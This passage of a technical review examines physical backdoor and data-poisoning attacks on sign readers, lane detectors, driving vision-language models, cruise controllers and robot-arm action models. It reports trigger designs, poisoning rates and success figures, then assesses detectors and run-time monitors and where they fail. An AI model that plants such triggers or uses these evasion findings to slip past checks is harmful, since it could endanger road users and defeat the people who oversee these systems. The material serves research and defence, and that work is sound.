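Zeng and colleagues say that the attack can "robustly generalize" to the physical world, but their evidence is a video and some screenshots from it. They report no success rate, distances or lighting conditions. A phone screen also produces its own light, so it keeps its colours in conditions where a printed patch would not.

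The test also lacks an important control. Because the patch is designed to look like a bullfrog to a network, it might fool even an unpoisoned one. That would make it a test-time attack, like Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. Comparing the patch with the white square and the noise can't rule this out, since neither of them resembles any class. Showing the Narcissus patch to a network trained on clean data would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report that control for the physical test.

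Dao and colleagues also object that Narcissus, which they accept as a physical attack with correct labels, relies on conspicuous computed patches instead of natural objects, making it less stealthy than their own method. This is fair if the attacker wants to get past a person who inspects the data. But Narcissus is more relevant to scene-only attacks, because its trigger is visible in the training images. An attacker could in principle print a patch, put it on real objects and let other people's cameras record it, but could not place Dao and colleagues' pixel edits in a street.

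A patch might not work as poison once it is filmed. If someone printed its 8 by 8 grid on a 10 cm sticker, the camera from the earlier examples would record each cell as less than one pixel wide beyond 25 metres. Most frames of an approaching car would then show a blurred square, which might work no better than the arbitrary triggers that failed in the digital tests.

Later work has reduced the computation that such attacks need. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that a fixed checkerboard of single pixels, which the attacker can write down without training any network, outperforms earlier attacks that use faint patterns and true labels. *WICKED ODDITIES* (2025) finds that an attacker can raise the success rate by choosing which of the target class's images carry the trigger. Neither result helps an attacker at the roadside much, because a camera on a moving car can't reliably record a pattern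 of single pixels, and the attacker doesn't control which images the upload filter selects.

### Conditions that seem to decide success

The table puts the main results side by side. All the labels were true.

| Experiment | What the training images contained | Access the attacker needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, natural settings | One class in a setting that no other class shared | Control over which pictures entered the data | More errors in five of nine trials with ten pictures |
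| Patel and colleagues | Billboards that matched the traffic lights | Billboards in a simulated town | Accuracy fell from 98% to between 34% and 77% at poisoned lights |
| Dao and colleagues, naive attack on faces | The target wearing sunglasses or a fake beard | The target's cooperation, or a way to supply pictures | 0% success |
| Dao and colleagues, gradient matching | Edited pictures without the trigger | Training files and the network's design | 62% to 100% success |
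| Zeng and colleagues, digital tests | A computed pattern across the image | Some of the target class's files | 86% to 99.9% success |
| Zeng and colleagues, physical test | A computed patch pasted into files | Some of the target class's files | A video without a success rate |

Patel and colleagues' billboards and Dao and colleagues' sunglasses were both ordinary pictures or objects with correct labels, but the billboards worked and the sunglasses failed completely. The share of poisoned examples doesn't explain the difference, because the billboards had an effect when placed at 8% of the lights, while the sunglasses failed even though they appeared in about 10% of the target's photographs. No study has changed the other conditions one at a time, so any explanation is an interpretation.

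The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed in how hard they were without the object. Before retraining, Patel and colleagues' network misread about a third of the second town's lights, so it had a lot of error to reduce, and relying on the billboards was a quick way to reduce it. Dao and colleagues started from a network already trained on a large collection of faces. It probably recognised the target easily with or without sunglasses, so relying on them would have reduced its error very little.

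The billboards were also more informative than the sunglasses. Each colour had its own picture, so the billboard alone could distinguish all three classes at a poisoned light. Sunglasses were linked to only one person out of 100, and other people in the dataset may have worn glasses too. The billboard experiment probably had about a hundred times as many poisoned images. It also measured the fall in accuracy, which includes any wrong answer, whereas Dao and colleagues counted only one particular wrong name.

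The file-based attacks can be read as ways to get around these conditions. Turner and colleagues made the class harder to recognise, Zeng and colleagues computed a trigger that already looked like the class, and Dao and colleagues imitated the effect of a false label. A person who places an ordinary object in a scene cannot do any of these things directly.

A small sticker on a stop sign is a poor candidate for this attack because the sign is easy to recognise, the sticker is small, other signs have similar stickers, and the stickered clips would be a tiny share of the class. An object would have a better chance of working where the right answer is hard to see in the image, as with a distant traffic light, and where the object is large and rarely appears with anything else. An experiment could test this by putting an ordinary object on one class of real signs, labelling every recording correctly,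 and checking whether the trained model misreads other signs that carry the object. None of these studies did that.

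## Lane detection, driving models and robot policies

Besides reading signs, a car's software has to find its lane and, in newer designs, decide how to steer and brake. Many models that control cars or robot arms learn by copying people, so the label on a recording is what the driver or operator did. An object in the road can change how people drive, so an attacker who can only alter the scene might have some influence over these labels. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't give the attacker that influence, because annotators will still label it a stop sign.

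### Traffic cones and lane detection

Lane detectors still learn from labels drawn by annotators, who mark the correct points along each lane boundary in the training images. The detector learns to output each boundary as a series of these points. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han and colleagues assumed that the attacker is a dishonest data vendor or annotation company that can poison a small share of the images but doesn't control training or know which kind of detector the developer will use.

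The trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one standing and one lying down, in the next lane close to the boundary. Single cones are common on roads, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the traffic datasets they checked. They edited the cones into the training images, adjusting their size to suit the camera.

In the false-label version of the attack, the attacker also redraws a lane boundary so that it leads the wrong way. Han and colleagues poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public lane dataset, and trained four detectors of different designs. They measured the angle between the directions to the true end of the lane and to the end the detector predicted. The table gives the average angle on 50 test images containing the cones.

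| Detector | No poisoned images | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set, caused most of the increase in error on images with the cones. On images without the cones, the poisoned detectors' average error stayed below 3°, about the same as before the poisoning. The researchers seem to have measured the angle in the image rather than on the road, so an error of 20° doesn't mean that a car would turn by 20°.

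The second version, which Han and colleagues call "clean-annotation", uses the same image-shrinking trick as TransCAB. At full size, an image shows a right-hand bend without cones, and its annotation is correct. After the developer's software shrinks the image, it shows a left-hand bend with cones, but the annotation still describes a right-hand bend. This version produced average errors of 21° to 35°. Like TransCAB, it requires the attacker to control the exact pixels in the files.

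Han and colleagues ran physical tests with real cones in a car park and on an ordinary road, using a small unmanned ground vehicle and a test car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one test, the ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. Few physical backdoor tests go as far as making a vehicle move. But the researchers present the tests in pictures and videos and give no success rate, so the attack's reliability is hard to judge.

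The backdoor came from edited training images, and the real cones only activated it. If someone had put the cones out while a fleet was collecting data, honest annotators would have marked the true lane boundaries, and the detector would have learned to ignore the cones.

Pasted cones can look out of place, so in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint a cone or a patch of mud into the road. Their attacker has the training data, knows the detector's design, and uses a similar detector to calculate which parts of the road affect the output most. The success rate ranged from 29% to 74% across three fixed positions. The full method improved on earlier attacks by an average of 10.87%. The calculated position would be of little use to someone placing a real cone on the street, because the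 cone's place in the image changes as the car approaches.

### When the label is what someone did

A model that copies drivers learns from camera images paired with the driver's steering, acceleration and braking. No annotator decides whether the driver was right. A reviewer can easily see that "speed limit" is the wrong label for a stop sign, but may not be able to tell whether a driver needed to slow down at a junction. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, point out that robot data has a similar problem, because many different movements can complete the same task and a recording therefore has no single correct action.

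Recorded actions work like correct annotations when an object doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Drivers still stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it, so the model learns to stop there.

An object that does change drivers' behaviour also changes the label. If a cone stands in the lane, drivers steer around it and the model learns to do the same, which is good driving rather than a backdoor. A hidden fault would require a coincidence like the one with the billboards and traffic lights. The object would have to appear where drivers slow down for another reason, such as a pothole barely visible on camera, and later appear where that reason is absent.

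Recorded actions do have one property that could help an attacker. With class labels, a model's top answer changes only when the wrong label outnumbers the right one. Actions are often numbers, and a model can average them. Suppose that a share $q$ of the drivers who pass an object brake at a rate $b$, the rest keep a steady speed, and nothing else in the images distinguishes the two groups. A model that minimises squared error then outputs

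$$\hat{a} = \arg\min_a \big[\, q\,(a-b)^2 + (1-q)\,a^2 \,\big] = q\,b$$

A minority of unusual recordings can affect what a driving model does. If 20% of drivers brake at 3 m/s² near an object and the rest don't brake, a model that learns the average action brakes at 0.6 m/s² whenever it sees the object. Some newer models learn how often each action was recorded and choose among them at those rates, so they would brake at 3 m/s² about one time in five.

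Cars might also upload more recordings of an object if it makes drivers brake hard. Volkswagen Group's cars, for example, can send data after full braking or a sudden swerve. But such an object is a hazard, so someone would probably remove it quickly.

Honest drivers also limit which faults an attacker can train into the model. They might brake or swerve near a strange object, but they won't accelerate towards a pedestrian. The most plausible result is a car that slows down for no good reason. Even that depends on the real cause of the drivers' braking being hard for the model to detect, because a model that can already predict the braking from a red light or a queue of traffic gains little by relying on the object.

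None of the driving and robot studies described here tested this. In each of them, and in the behavioural-cloning study mentioned at the beginning, the attacker altered files, controlled the training or supplied the actions.

### Driving models that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to choose what the car should do and conventional software to carry it out. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who has full access to such a model because they supply it to a car maker. They attacked LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which Yuan and colleagues later attacked with fluorescent ink.

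Ni and colleagues started with 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They used image-editing software to add a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant to each image, and a language model to rewrite the accompanying answer so that it recommended sudden acceleration or sudden braking. They note that placing real objects in many different locations and photographing them would have been ideal but too costly. An attacker who can change only the physical scene would have to use that method.

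The model was trained on each edited image together with the original image and its ordinary answer. Without the originals, it recommended the dangerous action for 96% to 100% of ordinary images, so a basic test would have exposed the fault. When trained on both, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 89.5% of test images with an edited-in balloon and 1.1% of images without one. The fire hydrant was the weakest trigger for acceleration, at 57.8%.

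Ni and colleagues ran their physical test on photographs they had taken or found online, including 100 of people holding a red balloon. The backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of these 100, which shows that the model recognised real balloons after learning from edited ones. The test did not use a car, and a complete driving system might have rejected advice to accelerate towards a person.

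When Ni and colleagues continued training a backdoored model, whose trigger was a football, on 3,000 clean images, the attack's success rate dropped to around zero. They argue that a company relying on someone else's model might lack the resources to do this, but a manufacturer with its own fleet could easily find 3,000 images.

Graffiti seems a more practical trigger for an outsider, since people already paint it on walls. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested it on DriveVLM, a small model that answers questions about images from six cameras around a car (not the larger driving system of the same name). The researchers used an image generator to add graffiti to walls and barriers in the training images, and translated the questions from English into another language, such as Chinese. The model was supposed to give the attackers'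 answer only when it received both the graffiti and the translated question.

The abstract reports a 90% success rate with 10% of the data poisoned. The detailed results show that 90% is an average over three poisoned shares, for the larger of two versions of the model:

| Trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and translation | 75% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
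| Translation alone | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Graffiti alone | 5% | 10% | 20% | 11.67% |

The translation accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Graffiti alone did better on the smaller version of the model, where it reached 65% with 10% of the data poisoned, but it still averaged only 30%. Wang and colleagues suggest that graffiti had limited effect because the image-processing part of the model, which they did not retrain, is robust to local changes in texture. The success rates are imprecise. They are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the researchers may have used only about 20 test examples with the trigger.

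Wang and colleagues also report that the backdoor improves the model's ordinary answers, which would make it harder to detect. Scores rose on some measures, such as BLEU-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. But they fell slightly on ROUGE-L and CIDEr in both versions of the model.

The attacker in this study alters the images, questions and answers, and controls the fine-tuning. The researchers did not test real graffiti. Someone who painted a wall would control neither the language of the question nor the recorded answer, so the 90% figure is almost no evidence of what that person could achieve.

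### A controller tuned on altered measurements

Below the software that chooses a path, a simpler controller keeps the car at the right distance and in the middle of its lane. Some of these controllers have only a few adjustable numbers. A PID controller, for instance, sets acceleration or steering from three terms:

$$u_k = K_p\, e_k + K_i \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d\, \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

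Here $e_k$ is the current error, such as the difference between the actual and desired distance to the car ahead, and $T_s$ is the time between measurements. The three terms depend on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Engineers can choose $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ with software that analyses recorded drives.

Burbano and colleagues poison those recordings by making small changes to the measurements and control signals. They calculate the changes so that the resulting controller remains stable and drives normally but overreacts to disturbances at one particular frequency. The quantity that they maximise is

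$$\lVert G \rVert_\infty = \sup_{\omega}\, \sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big)$$

which is the largest factor by which the controlled car amplifies a disturbance at any frequency $\omega$. In one of their cruise controllers, the largest gain was 14.3 decibels, or roughly a factor of five.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker drives ahead of the target car and repeatedly speeds up and slows down at the trigger frequency. In one simulated example, a full cycle took about 11 seconds. An ordinary car between them matches the attacker's changes in speed. The target car responds to these changes too late and too strongly, and eventually hits the ordinary car without involving the attacker in the collision.

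In simulation, clean controllers never crashed. With accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the attack caused a crash in 33% of tests with a PID controller and 78% with an LQR controller, another common type. With stronger acceleration, both figures rose to 100%. In a separate simulation, an attacker used road patches to disturb a backdoored car's estimate of its lane position, which at worst pushed 62% of the car's width over the lane line.

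Burbano and colleagues tested the driving manoeuvre physically, but not the road patches. They used two small laboratory robots travelling at about 1 metre per second. The rear robot, which had the backdoored controller, hit the front one in half of the runs when the front robot varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, and in every run when the variation was 0.5 metres per second or more. With a clean controller, the rear robot never hit the front one.

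Another driver can influence a fleet's measurements by driving oddly near its cars, without touching any files, but this would probably not plant this backdoor. Burbano and colleagues' attack depends on slightly false measurements, whereas here the tuning software would learn from accurate recordings of how the car responds.

### How robots get their demonstrations

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Each movement is typically a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on web data and then train it on demonstrations of robot tasks.

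In remote operation, a person controls the robot while software records the camera images and movements. Zhou and colleagues' operators controlled a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a desk-mounted knob that they could push, pull and twist. Other developers put cameras on people's heads or wrists, film them doing chores by hand and convert their movements into robot actions. Laboratories also share recordings in collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which combines data from many kinds of robot.

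Robots can be trained on few demonstrations per task. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm with about 200 per task. One dishonest operator could supply 1% of such a dataset in a few minutes, whereas 1% of a car fleet's data would be thousands of clips.

A stranger might be able to leave an object where robots or camera-wearing workers collect data, such as a shop or an office. The operator would usually carry out the instruction with the object in view, and the robot would learn to ignore the object. An operator might also move the object out of the way first. The robot could learn to do the same from these unaltered recordings, which would be harmless as long as it then completed its task.

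### Household objects that redirect a robot arm

Earlier attacks on these models mostly made the robot fail. In one of them, *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker controlled the training, and the triggers included a mug. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is working, illustrates a BadVLA attack in which the arm just moves away from the objects it should pick up. Zhou and colleagues wanted the robot to complete a different task chosen by the attacker.

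The GoBA attack assumes that the attacker can add demonstrations to a public dataset but knows nothing about the model and has no control over training. The trigger was a box with a toxic-material warning on it. In the poisoned demonstrations, the instruction still asked for an ordinary task, but a human operator made the robot arm pick up the box and put it on the right side of the table. The attacker controls the scene and the recorded action but doesn't need to edit any images.

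Zhou and colleagues used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks and 50 demonstrations per task. At an injection rate of 10%, the model π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of tests with the box present, and a second model, OpenVLA, did so in 58.4%. OpenVLA touched the box in most of its failures. Neither model became noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

The trigger's colour greatly affected success, but its size had surprisingly little effect. Small triggers often failed in the road experiments. The difference is probably because a robot's cameras are close to the table, so even a small object covers many pixels. Objects that were hard to grasp led to more failed attempts.

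*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the problem as a few mislabelled physical interactions in a very large dataset. "Mislabelled" fits GoBA because the recorded movement doesn't match the instruction. A reviewer who compared the recording with the instruction could notice that the robot had picked up the wrong thing.

In Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, the attacker changes more of each demonstration. Their attack, BackdoorVLA, adds an object to the images and a made-up keyword to the instruction, and replaces the recorded movements with those of another task. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, three simulated robot models completed the attacker's task in an average of 58.4% of tests. (The match with GoBA's OpenVLA result is a coincidence.)

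Li and colleagues also tested each half of the trigger separately. The keyword alone worked in 66.68% of tests, and the object alone in 46.21%. For OpenVLA, the object's success rate ranged from 5.3% to 98.9% across groups of tasks. As with the graffiti, the model learned words more easily than something in the scene, and an attacker who can only place objects cannot influence the words.

On a real Franka arm, BackdoorVLA worked in 50% of tests, with a blue cube and the keyword as the trigger. The arm completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks, so some of the failures probably happened because the robot has limited ability, not because the backdoor is weak.

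### One per cent of the demonstrations

Huang and colleagues reduced the poisoned share of demonstrations to 1%, or about five in a LIBERO group of 500. They found that simpler attacks rarely get the robot to complete the attacker's task with so few poisoned demonstrations. GoBA's success rate averaged about 13% across four models, and the best earlier method reached 15.5%.

Huang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of planting a backdoor in a robot model to conflict between the clean and poisoned parts of the training loss. In the model they examined, the clean and poisoned demonstrations pushed the parameters in conflicting directions 68% of the time, and the far more numerous clean ones tended to outweigh the poisoned ones. In Wenger and colleagues' face-recognition networks, by contrast, learning the backdoor hardly interfered with learning the ordinary task.

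Their own method first uses the model to optimise the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position in simulation. It then trains the model on clean and poisoned demonstrations through two separate sets of added parameters, limits the conflict between these sets, and merges them into one model. With this method, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of simulated tests, and its success rate at ordinary tasks fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

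So the 1% figure applies to an attacker who also controls the training. Someone who only contributed demonstrations could not carry out the second stage, and would need access to the same or a similar model to carry out the first. In one test using the full training method, the attack succeeded 20.4% of the time with an ordinary object and 86.4% with the optimised one. The optimised object still reached 68.8% with a simpler training method, so its design accounted for much of the improvement.

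It takes much less to make a robot fail. With 1% of the training data poisoned, GoBA's trigger caused the four models to fail their ordinary task in about 80% of tests, while clean models failed far less often. The robots nearly always moved towards the trigger object but often dropped it or put it in the wrong place. Such failures could be dangerous if a robot is carrying something hot or sharp, and an attacker doesn't need to control training to cause them.

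For the physical test, Huang and colleagues used an AgileX PiPER arm and four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl. They trained one model with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each task. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table, and the attackers wanted the arm to put the cup on a white plate. The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%), with rates from 40% to 70% across the four tasks. It failed its assigned task in 72 of the 80 trials.

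Those 72 failures overstate the backdoor's effect, because the same model failed 40% of its ordinary tasks without the cup. Huang and colleagues don't report how a clean model behaved on the real arm with the extra cup present, so the cup could have caused some of the disruption by getting in the way or being confused with another object. The 46 completed target tasks are better evidence, since a robot running a clean model probably wouldn't put the cup on the plate by accident.

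The table compares how often the robot completed the attacker's task.

| Study | Poisoned share | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 10% | 97.0% with π0, 58.4% with OpenVLA | Main tests in simulation only |
| Li and colleagues | 4% | 58.4% on average | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% | 78.2% on average | 57.5% |

Other recent attacks use different triggers. *BEAT* uses objects to redirect agents that plan their actions with a vision-language model, and notes that changes in viewpoint and lighting make objects harder to implant as triggers than text. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a particular state of the robot and the attacker changes the recorded actions, so the attack doesn't involve placing an object.

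### A stranger or a dishonest contributor

A stranger could use the cones, balloons and cups from the physical tests as triggers only if someone had already planted the backdoor. Anyone can put a blue cup on a table, but the cup redirected the robot arm because earlier demonstrations had shown the arm picking it up against instructions. An honest operator would not have recorded those demonstrations.

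GoBA requires the least access of the successful attacks. A dishonest contributor can carry it out by recording bad demonstrations, without editing images or knowing anything about the model. The false-label cone attack needs a dishonest annotator or data supplier. BackdoorVLA needs someone who can change the instructions and actions in a dataset, and Burbano and colleagues' attack needs someone who can alter measurements. Ni and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all gave their attackers control of training as well.

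A stranger who wants to disrupt a robot may find it easier to attack the model at test time than to poison its training data. *TRAP* (2026) describes such an attack, in which a computed patch redirects a vision-language-action model when the patch appears in the robot's camera view.

The difference between a stranger and a contributor is clearer for cars than for robots. A stranger who puts a cone on a road cannot control how passing drivers respond to it, but a contributor paid to wear a camera while tidying a kitchen chooses both what is on the counter and what to do with it, and could record GoBA-style demonstrations without any technical skill.

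## Detecting planted triggers and limiting their entry

A manufacturer can search for a backdoor without knowing who planted it or what the trigger is. Researchers have developed four main kinds of check, and each depends on an assumption about how poisoned images or backdoored models differ from clean ones. Most of the designers were thinking of pixel patterns pasted onto images, so the assumptions may not hold when the trigger is a real object.

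| Check | Method | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Compare the network's internal outputs for images with the same label and remove the odd ones | Poisoned images stand out inside the network |
| Reconstructing the trigger | Search for a small change that makes the model give one answer for any image | The trigger is smaller than any change that would do this in a clean model |
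| Checking images at run time | Disturb each new image, or compare the model's internal activity with normal use | The trigger still works in a disturbed image, or leaves an unusual trace |
| Retraining on filtered data | Train a new model without the images that the filter flagged | The filter caught the images that the backdoor depends on |

### Filtering the training data

Spectral Signatures, a widely used filter, starts from the list of numbers $h(x)$ that one of the network's layers outputs for each image $x$. For all images with the same label, it computes the average list $\mu$ and the direction $v$ in which the lists vary most. Each image then gets a score,

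$$s(x) = \big(v \cdot (h(x) - \mu)\big)^2$$

and the filter discards the images with the highest scores. If falsely labelled pictures of stickered stop signs are the main source of variation among the "speed limit" images, they should score highest. Activation Clustering, another filter, sorts the same kind of lists into groups and treats a suspicious group as poisoned.

Wenger and colleagues tested both filters on their backdoored face-recognition networks. They also tested Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, and STRIP, which checks images at run time. They used the six objects that had worked as triggers, at an injection rate of 25%. The table gives the share of poisoned photographs that each filter found, the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse flagged, and the share of test photographs with the trigger that STRIP caught.

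| Trigger | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% | 60% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 10% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 43% | 54% | 0% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44% | 48% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 0% | 39% |

When the researchers removed the photographs that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the network from scratch, the attack success rate fell by less than 2 percentage points. Their results on injection rates help explain why. The training set had about 430 clean photographs and 140 poisoned ones. Removing 43% of the poisoned ones left about 80, or nearly 16% of the remaining data, and an injection rate of 15% to 25% was enough for the attack to work.

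Activation Clustering did worse than guessing. It found at most about half of the poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones.

Wenger and colleagues attribute these failures to the use of real objects as triggers. Many of the same neurons respond to a face with and without a bandana, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the two sets of responses. A pasted block of random pixels is easier to separate because it looks like nothing else in the data.

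The high injection rate may also have weakened the filters. A filter that removes outliers works best when poisoned images are a small minority of their class, but in this experiment they outnumbered the target's clean images by about three to one, so the clean images may have been the outliers. Images of a planted object would make up a far smaller share of their class in fleet data, so the filters could work better there than these results suggest.

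### A filter that worked and three that didn't

Spectral Signatures did much better in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the sunglasses study. The researchers tested filters against their pixel-editing attack, in which the poisoned photographs are correctly labeled and show no sunglasses. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time.

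| Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 97.3% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 73.0% | 19.5% | 99.7% |
| Activation Clustering | 62.2% | 15.8% | 99.7% |
| SCAN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

The percentages fit a total of 37 poisoned photographs. If that total is right, Spectral Signatures missed one and the attack failed, while SPECTRE missed ten and the attack was as strong as before. Dao and colleagues think a small subset of the edited photographs causes most of the attack's effect. A filter's detection rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much safer the retrained model is.

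This test covered only one pair of people, and the attack requires access to the image files, so it is weak evidence about planted objects. Losing a fifth of the clean images would also be a serious problem for a fleet. In the invented dataset of a million clips, about 200,000 would be discarded, and many of them would probably show the rare situations that the upload filter was designed to select.

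An appendix to the same paper is more relevant, because it uses unedited photographs with true labels. The researchers chose a volunteer who wore black eyeglasses in most of the training pictures and added 23 photographs of that person in sunglasses. The network then gave this volunteer's name to 61.5% of the test photographs of a second volunteer in sunglasses.

To undo this, they measured how closely each of the first volunteer's pictures resembled the second volunteer in sunglasses:

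$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x) \cdot \mu_s}{\lVert h(x) \rVert \, \lVert \mu_s \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average of $h$ over photographs of the second volunteer wearing the sunglasses. Removing the 34 closest pictures and retraining cut the success rate to 6.0%, and the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed above 99%. Removing 34 of the first volunteer's pictures at random left the success rate at 70.0%.

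At least 11 of the 34 pictures were ordinary ones from the original data, and the final success rate was lower than the 26.2% the researchers had measured before adding any sunglasses. The filter had therefore also removed part of a false cue already in the original data.

The researchers needed photographs of the trigger to choose which pictures to remove. A manufacturer would have those only after something had gone wrong, so the method is better suited to cleaning up after an incident than to preventing one. The manufacturer could photograph the sticker on a misread sign, search the training data for similar images, and retrain without them.

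Filters also have a theoretical limit. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, filters cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data. For example, a tennis ball works as a trigger for models trained on ImageNet, although nobody planted it.

The argument applies most directly to an object with correct labels, since the training data contains nothing false. When labels are false, a filter has more to detect. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that filters work against many false-label and patch-style poisons, and recommends testing defences against attackers who adapt to them.

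### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A company that buys a model may never see its training data. Neural Cleanse needs only the model and some clean images. For each class $t$, it searches for a pattern $P$ and a mask $M$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(F((1-M)\odot x + M\odot P),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the altered images all produce the answer $t$, and the second penalises large masks. In a clean model, turning every image into a stop sign should require covering a lot of each image. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, Neural Cleanse flags the model.

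In Wenger and colleagues' test, it flagged six of the ten networks with the dot-sticker backdoor and none of those with the bandana or either tattoo. A bandana covers much of the face, so the mask that imitates it may be no smaller than the masks for other classes. But size can't fully explain the misses, because the tattoos were small and also escaped detection. A sticker on a sign might be easier to detect than a bandana, though these face experiments are weak evidence for that.

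Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, designed a search for wearable triggers. They trained 50 networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger, including sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches in various colours. Given a network and its target person, the method computes a rough pattern that makes the network output that person's name. It then places each of 50 similar accessories where it best matches the pattern and ranks them by how often they fool the network.

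An object of the right type and colour was among the top five for 74% of the networks. A brute-force search, which tried the objects at many positions and sizes without the rough pattern, achieved this for 56%. When Raj and colleagues added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the rates fell to 68% and 38%, which widened the gap. For triggers that combined two accessories, the rates were only 20% and 0%.

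Identifying a trigger is easier if someone already knows that the network has a backdoor. Raj and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect backdoors, using ten backdoored networks and ten clean ones. At the threshold they report, it detected 94% of the backdoored networks, a figure that is hard to reconcile with a test of ten, and flagged half of the clean ones. They suggest that some of these false alarms reflected accidental faults in the clean networks. A manufacturer might want to fix such faults anyway, but with so many false alarms, it could not tell from an alarm whether anyone had attacked.

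The accessories in these tests were pictures pasted onto faces, so the 74% doesn't measure how well the method would find a backdoor learned from real photographs. For road signs, a developer would also need a collection that included something like the attacker's sticker. A set of common stickers, cones and graffiti would be easy to assemble, but an attacker can choose an object that isn't in it.

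### Checks while the model is running

STRIP blends each new image with several random clean ones and measures how much the model's predictions vary. An ordinary stop sign blended with other images should produce many different predictions. If a trigger keeps the prediction the same whatever the other images show, STRIP flags the image.

When Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to flag 5% of clean photographs, it caught between 11% and 41% of the photographs with a trigger. They explain that real objects fade when STRIP overlays one picture on another, whereas a bright digital pattern remains visible. Against Dao and colleagues' attack, which used sunglasses as the trigger, STRIP and two other run-time checks caught none of the photographs with sunglasses. A fourth check caught 79.6% of them, but it also flagged 65.3% of the photographs without the trigger.

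Robots have another difficulty, because a robot model outputs movements and the right movement changes constantly. *TMT*, from October 2026, describes a detector that compares the model's internal activity with its activity during runs that the defender knows to be free of triggers. A vision-language-action model converts images and instructions into lists of numbers called tokens, which then pass through many layers. One part of the detector checks whether the tokens entering the model resemble those from clean runs. The other predicts how they will change between two neighbouring layers, and measures its error, roughly

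$$\left\lVert\, g(H_\ell) - \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert^2$$

where $H_\ell$ is the set of tokens at layer $\ell$, $\sigma_\ell$ is a typical size for the change, and $g$ is the predictor. The detector raises an alarm if either part's score exceeds its threshold.

The researchers fitted the detector to clean runs of three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others. Against GoBA, the attack in which a box with a toxic-material warning redirects the arm, the detector caught 83.43% of the runs with the box and raised false alarms in 8.57% of the runs without it. When it caught one, the alarm usually came almost as soon as the box appeared. An adapted version of STRIP caught 4%. When fitted to clean runs of all ten tasks, the detector caught 95.4%, with false alarms in 0.6% of clean runs.

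On a real WidowX arm, the detector caught every run with the GoBA trigger, with no false alarms, on two tasks outside its training data. Each task had only 30 runs, and a much simpler method that monitors the robot's state did equally well. The comparison omits STRIP because repeated blending was too slow for the robot.

This is the strongest result described here for a run-time check against a physical trigger, but false alarms could still make the detector hard to use. If the trigger appeared in one of every 1,000 runs on unfamiliar tasks, then in 100,000 runs the detector would correctly flag about 83 and falsely flag about 8,560, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

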